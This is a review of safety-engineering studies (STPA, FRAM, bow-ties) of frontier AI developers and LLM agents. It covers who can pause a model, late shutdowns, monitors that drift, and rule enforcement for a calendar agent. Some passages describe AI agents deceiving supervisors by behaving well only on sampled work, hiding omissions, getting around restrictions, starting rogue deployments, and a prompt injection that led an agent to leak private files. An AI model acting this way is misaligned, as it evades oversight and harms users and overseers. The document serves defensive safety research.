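| Allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete | Executive safety officer | Not stated |
| Pause or restrict a model, or switch to a weaker trusted one, if confidence in it drops | Not stated | Not stated |
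| Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources a model may use | Not stated | Not stated |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | Not stated | The incident itself |

Public documents cover monitoring and code review in the most detail. Carlucci and colleagues' questions about these areas are mainly quantitative, such as whether a 30-minute delay is short enough for the speed at which an agent works. The documents cover who sets policy and who coordinates in much less detail. Four of the 21 control actions have no named controller: the three in the table and the assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which SB 53 requires.

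Feedback is missing from five rows, including both rows for the executive safety officer. The officer decides how far to scale up and deploy models, and may allow a model into use before its audit is complete, but the documents don't specify what information they receive about either decision. The manager in the release case does get a weekly report.

The documents also don't name anyone who maintains the rules behind the safeguards, such as a list of approved commands that a program may use to block all others. Suppose engineers add two exceptions to the list each week, each for a good reason. After a year the list has about 100 exceptions, and a reviewer who approves them one at a time never considers what they allow in combination.

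Carlucci and colleagues also find that somebody has the authority to expand deployment, by letting a model into use before its audit, but they find nobody with the authority to contract it. However, one row of their own table lets the executive safety officer "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, which seems to include contracting it. The narrower gap is that nobody in the documents is responsible for pausing a model that is already in use. Pausing is still the more urgent power, since a company can usually wait a week to expand deployment but may have only minutes to stop it.

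### Absent from the documents or absent in practice?

When a public document doesn't name who can pause a model, perhaps nobody at the company has that authority, perhaps a particular manager has it but the company has never said so, or perhaps someone has it but a more senior person can overrule them. Each case needs a different remedy, and STECA can't distinguish between them.

Carlucci and colleagues treat a gap as a finding about the published governance structure and accept that an internal owner may exist. They also planned a second pass, in which they compared the model's requirements with outside research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative reporting. Each requirement was marked evidenced, violated or unknown, and each "unknown" becomes a specific disclosure request to the developer. But the paper gives no totals for these verdicts, so a reader can't tell how many of the roughly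 50 items point to a real problem and how many reflect only a lack of public information.

The count of 50 also depends on which practices the analysts treat as gaps when public documents don't mention them. If the whole industry takes a practice for granted, they assume that the generic company has it and record gaps only in how the company governs it. That is sensible, because few companies would publish something as basic as a password requirement for staff. But another analyst could draw the line elsewhere and get 30 items or 80.

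The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides some independent support for the finding about pausing. Seven experts graded nine AI companies, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. The index concluded that it remains unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Google DeepMind's survey answers did not resolve this, although the survey may not have asked about it.

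OpenAI's public documents, by contrast, do describe the relevant structure. The concern is that the company's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that ability. This is close to Mylius's scenario, in which the security staff know what to do but can't insist on it. An analyst who used STECA only to look for missing names would mark this part of OpenAI's structure as complete.

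A developer could close many of the gaps with little effort by publishing a page of job titles, so that regulators and journalists would know whom to ask. The page would not show whether the person in a given job can be reached at night, has the technical means to stop a model, or would keep the job after stopping one.

### Four reasons for a late shutdown

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues simplified the company to three controllers. The safety and security team oversees both the software engineer and the coding agent, the engineer instructs the agent, and the agent writes code for the company's codebase. The seven control actions include stopping the agent and changing its permissions. The STPA omits the executives included in the STECA model, so it can't show what happens when one of them opposes a shutdown.

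Carlucci and colleagues single out one UCA, the late shutdown, in which the safety and security team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output. They link it to the hazard of safeguards that do not match the deployed model, which is much like H-2 in the release case. Their table sorts the loss scenarios into 35 general types, though the text gives the number as "approximately 30". Four of the 35 types explain the late shutdown. The remedies below are examples.

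| Reason for the delay | Class | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows that it should stop the agent, but the company's procedure takes too long | 1 | Let the person on duty decide |
| The warning waits in a queue or gets lost | 2 | Send urgent warnings directly to a person |
| The warning arrives among so many routine ones that nobody notices it | 2 | Reduce false alarms and rank the rest |
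| Other software has already picked up the harmful output | 4 | Hold the agent's changes before they go live |

Suppose an agent finishes a code change every five minutes, and each change goes live automatically. At noon it makes a harmful one. The warning reaches a person at 12:30, and getting approval for a shutdown takes another 15 minutes. By 12:45 the agent has finished nine more changes, any of which may build on the first. Instant approval would prevent only three of the nine. Holding every change for an hour would keep all ten from going live, but it would also delay all of the agent's work by an hour. Carlucci and colleagues include a constraint of this type, which requires the company to slow the agent down or hold its output until the reviewers catch up.

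The delay can be much longer than 30 minutes if the monitor checks a session only after it ends. Developers let agents run continuously for hours or even days. In an eight-hour session at the same pace, the agent would finish 96 changes, and all of them would be live before the monitor checked the first. SecurityBrief New Zealand, reporting on OpenAI's monitor, noted that a shorter delay would improve security and could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

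As in the release case, none of the four reasons requires a broken part. An FMEA analyst with a time limit for the whole sequence could still find the same delay by adding up the steps, but STPA makes the analyst ask what "too late" means.

The study could be more precise on that point. As worded, the unsafe control action (UCA) covers every shutdown that responds to harmful output, since the output has to exist before anyone can respond to it. The UCA would be more useful with a limit, such as "after the change has gone live". The release manager's two-day limit in UCA-6 serves the same purpose.

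Comparing the two studies reveals another gap in Carlucci and colleagues' table. One of their scenario types covers a controller who knows the safe action but would face personal or organisational consequences for taking it. The table links this type to an engineer who stops the agent too late and to a safety team that never stops it, but not to a safety team that stops it too late, which is almost exactly the scenario Mylius describes. The language model that did the sorting may have dropped the link, or the analysts may have thought the cases similar enough to leave it out. Either way, the four reasons in the table are not the only ones.

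### Controls that weaken in everyday use

FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel described in a 2012 book, starts from the observation that people do the same task a little differently each time. The analyst divides the work into functions and records up to six aspects of each: its input, output, what has to be true before it starts, the resources it uses up, what regulates it, and its time limits. Two functions are connected when the output of one is, for example, the input of the other or a rule that regulates it. The analyst then asks what happens if several connected functions are at the poor end of their normal range at the same time.

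Carlucci and colleagues use six functions. In the four main ones, a developer assigns work to the agent, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept it, and a monitor checks the agent's activity. Two supporting functions provide computing infrastructure and set policy. A harmful change can get through when several variations, each within the normal range, occur together: the developer's instructions are a little vague, the agent misreads them and writes plausible code that removes a security check, the reviewer is busy, and the monitor's score arrives after the decision.

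In a pattern called correlated control drift, safety controls weaken together over weeks and months. Staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions and don't withdraw them. They delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows, so each change gets less attention. Each of these adjustments is reasonable on its own, but the wish to work faster, tiredness with false alarms, and growing trust in the agent cause all of them, so they reduce safety at the same time.

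Small declines in several checks can multiply into a large increase in risk. Suppose a harmful change has to get past three independent checks, and each misses 10% of such changes. Then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, gets past all three. If each check drifts until it misses 20%, eight in 1,000 get through. The person responsible for each check sees its miss rate double, while the company's risk rises eightfold. If each check's specification allows a miss rate of up to 20%, all three would still pass an FMEA. The true increase could be larger, because checks that share a policy tend to start missing the same changes.

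In the pattern called model swap discontinuity, an upgrade suddenly changes the agent's behaviour while the monitor and review rules still suit the previous model. According to Carlucci and colleagues, this could happen when staff get a new model before testing is complete or before the company has monitors suited to it. The executive safety officer in the STECA model has the authority to create this situation by allowing temporary use before an audit, and, at least in the public documents, nobody is responsible for correcting the resulting mismatch.

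A developer can guard against a model swap more easily than against drift, because a swap happens on a particular date. The deployment software could give a new model only its predecessor's most restricted permissions until engineers have tested the monitor on it. Drift is gradual, so a weekly check would show little change. To detect it, the company would need to compare this year's exceptions, miss rates and review times with last year's.

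In the other two patterns, the agent influences its own reviewers. Over months, the agent writes more of the code, tests and documentation that people and programs use as a standard for judging its later work, so a consistent mistake can become part of the standard. The agent also explains each change it proposes. A reviewer who reads the explanation first may check only whether the code matches it, not whether the change was a good idea. Carlucci and colleagues point out that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

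All four patterns are hypotheses, because Carlucci and colleagues had only the published descriptions to work from. FRAM analysts normally watch people work, since actual practice differs from the official procedure. The method also normally assumes that technology varies little, and they had to change that assumption because an agent's output can vary as much as a person's.

A more serious limit is that FRAM assumes everyone is trying to do the job well under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately looked for the weakest check would break this assumption. In the example of the three checks, it would choose harmful changes that all three are likely to miss, rather than sending them at random and having one in 1,000 succeed. Developers have already reported agents getting around restrictions during internal use, so the assumption is doubtful for at least some of these systems. The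 patterns can still occur without such intent, which is all Carlucci and colleagues claim.

They also report discarding two patterns. They judged the first, data leaking out as a side effect of other work, unrealistic given the company's safeguards. The second, gradual decay of the control software, turned out to be ordinary software maintenance. Reporting what a method failed to produce is unusual and helpful; the aviation summaries of STPA contain nothing similar. But the first decision relies on safeguards that are partly assumed, so a developer with weaker safeguards should include that pattern in its analysis.

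### What a developer's own data could settle

Carlucci and colleagues expected the lack of inside information to be a bigger obstacle than it was. Public documents were enough to build a plausible model and find hazards in it, but not to show whether any of the hazards occur or how serious they are, so the findings are not ranked. For example, a missing name on a regulatory report and a missing power to pause a model each count as one absent controller, though most people would fix the missing power to pause first.

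The study claims that its three methods produced findings that tests of the model alone would not have produced. This is true almost by definition, because a test of a model can't show who is allowed to switch it off. The study excluded FMEA, fault trees and bow-ties before it began, for reasons of principle, so it offers no evidence on whether those methods would have found the late shutdown or the model swap.

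Developers could easily check some of the findings using internal data. The paper recommends that they track how much agent activity they monitor, how long they take to act on an alert, how many changes each reviewer handles, and the number and age of exceptions to the permissions. If drift is real, exceptions should accumulate while review quality falls over the same months, so a company where exceptions accumulate but review quality stays the same doesn't fit the pattern. To check the effect of a model swap, engineers could compare the monitor's miss rate in the weeks before and after an upgrade. Since some of these figures could help an attacker, Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries and giving an outside auditor the full data in confidence.

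Related studies have mostly looked at other kinds of organisation. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, list prompts that help an analyst think of AI-specific causes at each point in a control loop. They demonstrate the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages. They leave more complex arrangements for later, including systems with several AI agents and systems in which people and AI share the role of controller, both of which a frontier developer has. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) combines STPA with algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms that organisations use, to map how AI is governed more generally.

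No published STPA, STECA or FRAM study of a frontier developer appears to use the developer's own operational data. The evaluation organisation METR did receive such data for another purpose, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally, and access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it very hard to stop.

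METR organised its evidence under those three headings and did not build a control structure, so the report's summary doesn't establish who can pause a model or how long that takes. It does show that four competing companies will share some of the information an STPA needs. But any company could withdraw without the public knowing, and could have its non-public information removed or anonymised. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. An STPA on the same terms might lose its organisational findings first, because few companies would want to publish that their research leaders had overruled the security team.

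Mylius proposes a smaller trial that a developer could run by itself. One or two people would choose a single threat, learn STPA, interview the staff who know the system, and write up the UCAs and loss scenarios. He thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. The analysts would then compare their results with the hazards the company already knew about, and record their hours and the severity of any new hazards. The company could also have two other people spend the same number of hours on an FMEA of the same system, which would provide the comparison Google's pilot lacked.

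## Studies of language model applications and agents

A small comparison of this kind exists for an AI product, but not for a developer. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied FMEA and STPA to an image generator that artists use to turn written descriptions into pictures. The lead author did both analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each method at each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with other models in a product, and using the product. The analyses drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had worked on such models.

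| Stage | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 failure modes | 22 UCAs |
| Combining the models | 14 failure modes | 16 UCAs |

The similar counts mean little, because the researchers did not aim for complete lists. Both methods covered filters that remove too much or too little from the training data. Using FMEA, the researchers also found a problem they believed was new. A filter against foreign-language text might delete new English words that particular social groups use, and the generator would then work badly for artists from those groups. They found this with STPA too, along with problems between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send them too late for the product team to build the filters.

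The FMEA went through the filtering steps one at a time, and sending requirements was not one of them. An analyst could have added it, and one row of the study's FMEA lists a missing requirement as a cause of unfiltered data. As in the release case, STPA had the advantage of making the analyst look at what passes between the parts, here with equal hours spent on each method. But one person did both analyses, so ideas from the first could carry over to the second, and nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The researchers call the study illustrative. They also write that STPA revealed "some of the same novel insights" as the FMEA, which suggests that the FMEA had some of its own.

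### When advice becomes a command

The argument for using STPA on AI products is slightly older. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applied seven of Leveson's lessons to AI months before ChatGPT was released, with examples from policing, self-driving cars and public benefits. He writes that a controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the process, and a model of how the process works.

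Dobbe's clearest example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt and had to sell their homes. He says the system used illegitimate inputs and had no model of what a false accusation does to a family. He thinks the designers would naturally have identified the hazard if they had modeled those effects. That is plausible, but he made the argument after the harm had come to light.

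In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) carried out STPAs of a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automatic insulin doser, and text-to-image tools. People who develop such systems helped them. For the insulin doser, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months.

The sepsis case is the most relevant to language models, because many of them also give advice. The warning is feedback when clinicians may ignore it. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the warning becomes a command, and the software moves above the clinician in the control structure. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 warnings are false and clinicians would overrule 60 of those. Making the warning a command would then raise the number of babies who get an unnecessary test from 40 to 100. The software's accuracy would stay the same, so an audit of the model alone would not reveal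 the change.

The study also offers PHASE, a guide that adapts STPA to AI. It adds a class of loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities change, through retraining or wider use, faster than its safeguards. Rismani and colleagues say traditional STPA typically leaves these scenarios out because it assumes fixed capabilities. But the release case is such a change, and the ordinary grid covers it in the context of UCA-2. The new class is therefore more useful as a reminder to look for these changes than as a new kind of cause.

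None of the three products is an agent. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and choices, and they suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists.

### Prompts for each part of the control loop

Barrett and colleagues wrote their prompts for the last step of an STPA. Each prompt names a characteristic of AI that could cause trouble in a simple loop where people supervise a process that contains an AI.

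In the paper's invented example, an intelligence agency has legal access to the chats of suspected terrorists, and an AI agent reads them and alerts intelligence officers when somebody is planning a bombing. Supervisors check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats, compare the flags with intelligence from other sources, and update the agent. The hazard is that a bomb threat goes unidentified. In the table below, the actuator row comes from the general list, and the other rows come from the agency example.

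| Part of the loop | Prompt | Cause that it brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm (the supervisors' decision rule) | People come to depend on a valuable AI | Supervisors keep using the agent's flags instead of correcting its mistakes |
| Process model | The AI changes through updates or learning | Supervisors add a keyword, and the agent becomes worse at detecting other threats without their realising it |
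| Controlled process | The AI ranks its goals differently from its supervisors | The agent puts privacy first and does not flag chats that would identify people |
| Sensors | The AI can deceive | The agent predicts which chats supervisors will sample and behaves well only on those |
| Actuators | The AI can interfere with the check on who is giving orders | The agent rejects a genuine order by treating the sender as an impostor |
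| Delays | An update needs testing and approval | Plotters change how they communicate before the update takes effect |

The first prompt, about dependence, helps find a cause that better monitoring would not remove, since the supervisors may already know about the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent reads 10,000 chats a week and a person can read 500. The agency would need 20 trained readers to replace it. If those readers have left, the supervisors can either keep a faulty agent or read almost nothing, and both are unsafe. To prevent this, the agency has to arrange to keep enough readers for the most dangerous suspects, long before it needs them.

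The prompt about updates suggests an easier precaution. Engineers who add a keyword will naturally test whether the agent now flags it. They should also repeat all the earlier tests, because a small change in the agent's instructions can affect how it judges chats that don't contain the keyword.

When the cause is a delay, the analyst can quantify it. If plotters adopt new code words every four weeks, and the agency takes three weeks to notice and deploy an update, the agent can recognize the current code words for only one week in four, however well it detects the old ones.

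The sampling provides weak feedback even without deception. Suppose the agent misses two real threats among its 10,000 chats each week, and supervisors read 100 of the unflagged ones. They have about a 2% chance each week of reading at least one of the threats, so they would take almost a year on average to discover the problem. They could learn much sooner by planting invented bomb plots among the chats and counting how many the agent flags, provided it can't tell them from real ones.

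Such tests would also help with two scenarios that look the same to the supervisors, who may notice unflagged chats containing a keyword in both. In the first, the agent stops flagging the keyword because it has found better signs of a bomb plot. In the second, the agent has decided that a certain group is harmless and hides its omissions. Barrett and colleagues point out that ordering the agent to flag the keyword again could increase the danger in the first scenario. In the second, the supervisors need to intervene, though a new order may not be enough.

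The list of losses contains only one item, a bomb exploding in a crowded area. It omits false accusations, although the agency's goals mention keeping false alarms within limits and one row of the detailed results includes people harmed by them. An analyst who followed the list strictly would have little reason to examine false accusations, even though they were the main harm in the Dutch scandal.

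Barrett and colleagues found their prompts straightforward to apply, but they had written both the prompts and the example. They did not compare their results with those from another method or from an analyst working without the prompts.

The prompts cover one human-controlled loop during normal operation. They leave out systems with several agents, controllers that are AI or combine people and AI, systems that improve themselves or modify their own training, and malicious people. The work does not address whether anyone should build more capable systems, and it leaves open whether the prompts would apply to AI far more capable than people.

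Alignment is also excluded, although several prompts mention AI systems with the wrong goals as a possible cause of lost control. These prompts can help an analyst remember that supervisors may be wrong about an agent's goals, but they offer no way to give it the right ones.

These exclusions put the release case outside the scope, because its classifier is an AI controller. The variation in which the new model labels training examples for the classifier is even further outside, because the model then helps to change its own safeguard.

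### A calendar agent reveals a medical appointment

The prompts help an analyst list more causes, but somebody still has to turn the list into controls. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for agents with a narrow task. Its example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar, using three tools that list events, change an event and send an email.

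The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, from noon to one the next day. The agent finds a work meeting with Bob at noon and asks whether to move it to three o'clock. The user agrees. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues in an email that reveals the appointment.

Each tool worked as intended. The first returned the events, the second moved the right meeting, and the third delivered the email. No attacker was involved. The user approved the new time but not the wording of the email.

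Attackers can also exploit combinations of ordinary actions. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which planted instructions caused an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing changes are both ordinary actions for a coding agent.

One possible safeguard is a second language model that checks each email before it goes out. Doshi and colleagues object that it might not recognise an appointment's title as sensitive and might also block harmless emails. They want rules that ordinary software can enforce without judging what a sentence means.

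To find the rules, they start with the people affected and what each of them values.

| Step | Privacy | Notice of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | The user | The other people attending an event |
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | People learn of a change late |
| Requirement | Emails include only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user authorises it | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about each change |
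| Specification | Event details are private to anyone who is not attending, and so is anything derived from them. An email must leave out data that is private to its recipient. | One email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event |

Software can't check the requirements as written, because it has no definition of "essential" or "promptly". The specifications replace these words with conditions on data and on the order of tool calls. The privacy specification limits where information may flow, and the notice specification is a temporal constraint, which requires one event to follow another.

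The privacy specification has an important advantage over the second language model, which is that nobody has to recognise that the medical appointment's title is sensitive. Bob is not attending the appointment, so all its details are private from him, whatever its title.

This is a shortened form of STPA. As Doshi and colleagues describe it, the analyst goes from losses to harmful behaviour and then to requirements, without drawing a control structure, filling in the grid of unsafe control actions or writing loss scenarios. The missing steps might have improved the second specification. Suppose the calendar's server rejects the agent's attempt to move the meeting. In Thomas's scheme this is class 3, a correct command that is not carried out. The specification still requires an email after each attempt, so Bob hears about a move that never happened and arrives three hours late. The rule should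 apply only to changes that succeed.

### Four kinds of rule

Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers.

| Tier | What it does | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Always forbids an action | Private data may not flow into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires an action | An email to each attendee must follow a change |
| Allowlist | Permits an action without asking | The first notice to each attendee may go out at once |
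| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

Software outside the agent would inspect every tool call before it ran, so the agent could not break a rule even if it misunderstood the rule or was tricked into ignoring it.

This software needs tools to be labeled, but labels are optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard many agents use to connect to their tools. Doshi and colleagues would require each tool to declare what it can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. If a label is "unsure", the software asks the user.

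The tiers exist partly because people who have to confirm everything soon stop reading the questions. Suppose the agent sends 60 emails a week and only three might contain private information. A user who is asked about only those three may think about each one, but a user who is asked about all 60 will probably approve every email, including the three that might contain private information.

The rules can also conflict. A language model processes its instructions and tool results as one text, so anything in that text can influence what it writes next. A cautious engineer might therefore treat everything the agent writes after listing the user's events as derived from private data. Doshi and colleagues mention such a policy, which blocks all email once the agent has listed events. But the agent has to list events to find a scheduling conflict, and the mustlist requires an email after each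 change, so the agent could never move a meeting without breaking one of the two rules.

Doshi and colleagues also suggest a more flexible policy, which hides unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email so that it can't reveal them. This requires software that can identify unrelated events, which is fairly easy for a calendar because each event has its own record and list of attendees.

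### What a bounded check proves

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. They described the tools, messages, labels and steps, and defined a leak as private data reaching a tool that should not receive it. Alloy's analyser then searched for a sequence of steps ending in a leak.

Without the rules, the search quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an outside email, but with the rules it found none. Useful sequences were still possible, such as creating an event, moving it and telling the participants. This matters because an agent that can't do anything would also pass the test for leaks.

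The search covers every sequence up to a chosen length. If the limit were ten tool calls, three tools would give 3^10, or 59,049, sequences of ten calls, not counting variations in the messages. A person testing the agent by hand would try only a tiny fraction of them. However, the search would miss a leak that needed 11 calls. Engineers who use such checks assume that design mistakes usually show up in small examples, which is reasonable for a calendar but does not prove that longer sequences are safe.

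Within its limits, the check proves that the rules are strong enough to prevent a leak in the system as described, but not that a running agent matches the description.

| Assumption in the model | How it could be false in a running agent |
|---|---|
| The labels are correct | A tool labels the medical appointment "public" |
| The tools do only what they declare | The email tool also attaches the day's calendar |
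| Every action goes through the checks | The agent can also browse the web and posts the details there |
| The rules cover the important losses | The agent cancels a meeting with the company's biggest client and promptly tells everyone |

In STPA terms, the software that enforces the rules is itself a controller, and the labels are part of its process model. A wrong label leads the software to approve a dangerous email, just as false information leads the release manager to approve the new version. An STPA of the enforcement software would therefore be a sensible next step.

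Another limit is that neither specification prevents errors like the cancelled meeting, although Doshi and colleagues name wrongly rescheduled meetings and deleted events among the agent's risks. The software can't tell from the labels alone that a meeting is important. An engineer could add a rule that requires confirmation before any deletion, but the user would then have to answer more questions.

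Doshi and colleagues have not yet tested the rules on a working agent. They plan to build software that intercepts tool calls, and to measure how many risky combinations the rules cover and how tired users get of the questions.

The approach may suit the release example better than the calendar example. The requirement to block any release without a validation record for its model and classifier is already a temporal rule of this kind. The deployment software would need to check only a few releases a month, without interpreting any text, but the check wouldn't show whether the validation was any good.

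### Findings without a running system

None of these studies tested a finding on a running system.

| Study | System | Who did the analysis | Main finding | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobbe, 2022 | Policing software, a self-driving feature, Dutch benefits | One academic, from published accounts | Safety depends on constraints outside the AI component | By explaining harm that had already happened |
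| Rismani and colleagues, 2023 | Text-to-image product | University and Google researchers | Requirements may reach the product team too late | By comparing STPA with an FMEA |
| Rismani and colleagues, 2024 | Sepsis warning, insulin doser, text-to-image tools | Academics, with help from developers | An AI can change from adviser to controller | Against earlier research and experts' views |
| Barrett and colleagues | Invented chat-monitoring agent | AI governance researchers | AI-specific causes exist in each part of the loop | By working through their own example |
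| Doshi and colleagues | Example calendar agent | University researchers | Two losses can become enforceable rules | With a bounded check of a formal model |

Doshi and colleagues use the strictest check, but it tests the rules rather than the search for hazards. They start with the leaked appointment and then derive a requirement that forbids it. Their example shows that an analyst can express this hazard in STPA's terms, but not that an analyst using STPA would have found it.

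There appears to be no published STPA of a medical chatbot or of a product in which several language model agents work together. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues listed only three earlier applications of STPA to frontier AI, none of them a study of a deployed language model product. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to language model tools that help with hazard analysis.

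Products with several agents probably need a hazard analysis most, because agents that are safe separately can still cause trouble together. Suppose the user and Bob each have a calendar agent that can move meetings without asking. The user's agent moves their meeting from noon to three o'clock, when Bob is busy, so Bob's agent moves it back and the user's agent moves it again. If each move takes a minute, the agents move the meeting 60 times in an hour and send at least 60 emails. Both agents still obey their specifications, which are to leak no private information and to send an email after every change. An analyst who included Bob's agent in the control structure could ask what happens when two controllers give opposite commands, and limit how often the agents may move the same meeting.

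Researchers could test a running calendar agent without much difficulty by giving it 1,000 invented scheduling conflicts, first without the rules and then with them, and counting the leaks, missing notices and harmless emails blocked. If no leaks occurred in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The trials would complement the Alloy check because they could expose wrong labels and tools that malfunction, while the formal search covers rare sequences that the trials might miss. To test STPA as well as the rules, a second team would have to write its own rules from an FMEA without having seen the leaked appointment.

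## Bow-ties with probabilities attached

Counting leaks in 1,000 trials would give a failure rate for the calendar agent's rules. In a bow-tie, such a rate is a barrier's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the barrier fails when needed. STPA does not use these numbers. An analyst who adds them to a bow-tie can estimate how likely the top event is and which barrier is most worth improving.

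### From one path to the whole diagram

A threat causes the top event only if it occurs and every barrier on its path fails. The path's probability is therefore a product:

P(path) = P(threat) × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

The top event of the release bow-tie is "The service runs a model on which nobody has validated the classifier". This example uses invented probabilities for one year. There is a 40% chance that the release manager orders a wide release of an unvalidated version. The deployment software fails to block one such order in ten, and a second manager who checks the validation record also fails to block one in ten. This path has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.4%.

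There is also a 20% chance that the manager orders a rollback before the safeguards team has restored the old classifier. Rollbacks are urgent, so the second manager doesn't check them. The software is the only remaining barrier, so the path has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%.

The developer avoids the top event only if it avoids both paths. If they are independent, the union formula gives:

P(top event) = 1 − (1 − 0.004) × (1 − 0.02) = 2.39%

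*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for an attacker who can enter a network by phishing or through a software flaw.

Adding the two paths' probabilities gives 2.4%, which is close enough. The sum is exact if the paths can't happen together. If they are independent, it is too high by at most half the square of the sum, or about 0.03 percentage points here. The error matters when paths are likely. If two independent paths have probabilities of 40% and 30%, the sum is 70%, but the chance of at least one happening is 58%.

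The rollback threat is half as likely as the release threat, yet its path is five times as likely because it has one fewer barrier. Having the second manager check rollbacks too would cut the total from 2.4% to about 0.6%. Making that manager infallible on releases would cut it only to 2%.

On the right side of the diagram, the probability of a consequence is the probability of the top event multiplied by the PFD of each mitigative barrier. If a single mitigative barrier works half the time, the consequence has a probability of about 1.2% a year.

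Strictly, each PFD has to describe the barrier's performance after the threat has occurred and the earlier barriers have failed. Multiplying these conditional probabilities is an application of the chain rule and does not require independence, as Anterola and colleagues point out for the steps of a cyberattack. An analyst who has only each barrier's overall failure rate has to assume the barriers fail independently in order to multiply the rates.

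### Barriers that fail together

The software and the second manager both rely on the validation record, so one false record can get past both. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure, and CCPS's test of independence is meant to rule it out. In practice, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the term covers dependencies that seem important but that a plant's fault and event trees do not show explicitly. An analyst who knows the shared cause can add it to the tree separately.

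For the rest, the most common tool is the beta factor, β, the share of a barrier's failures that come from a cause that disables the other barriers too. For two barriers with the same PFD, q:

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the chance that a shared cause defeats both barriers, and the second is the chance that they fail independently. With a PFD of 0.1 and a β of 0.2, the result is 0.02 + 0.0064, or about 2.6%, compared with 1% for independent barriers. The probability of the release path then rises from 0.4% to about 1.1%.

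Shared causes also limit what further barriers can achieve. Each barrier in this table has a PFD of 0.1.

| Barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 0.2 | All fail, if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.0% | 10% |

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the two extremes for ten barriers to show how much depends on correlation. In the more realistic middle column, the last seven barriers add almost no protection. A developer with two barriers would do better to add a weak barrier that fails for different reasons than a much more reliable one with the same weakness as the first two. If the weak barrier fails half the time but shares no causes of failure with the others, all three fail 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.1% with the more reliable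 barrier.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions in which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions are shared. One is that a developer won't accept the loss of performance that safety requires. A company under competitive pressure might abandon several techniques at once for that reason, however different they are technically. The analysis is theoretical and gives no value for β.

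In established industries, engineers can estimate β with a checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 that scores a system's design and operation, and they have decades of operating experience. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that a higher chance of common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of a defect's seriousness. When its analysts assess a defect in one component, they also raise the common-cause probability for the redundant components beside it. Similarly, when testers defeat a classifier, an AI developer could lower its confidence in any other safeguard trained on the same examples.

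Measurements of shared failure among AI safeguards are only starting to appear. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested programs that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. Two language model judges each missed about a tenth of the dangerous actions, and both missed the same action about a twentieth of the time, roughly five times the rate expected if their failures were independent. This is equivalent to a β of nearly one half. When a judge was combined with a fixed set of rules, their failures were close to independent.

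Yang also found that a safeguard's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. An extra package of rules improved the rule set's results when the rule set was used alone, but caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed. The tests had no attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and some actions may have been hard for every judge to recognise. An attacker who knew the rules could write a dangerous action that none of them matched, so near-independence on a fixed test set cannot be assumed to hold under attack.

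### A 12.8% chance of losing control

A preprint posted in June 2026 uses bow-tie arithmetic to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its bow-tie has six threats, six consequences and a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for every barrier. The median estimate is 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

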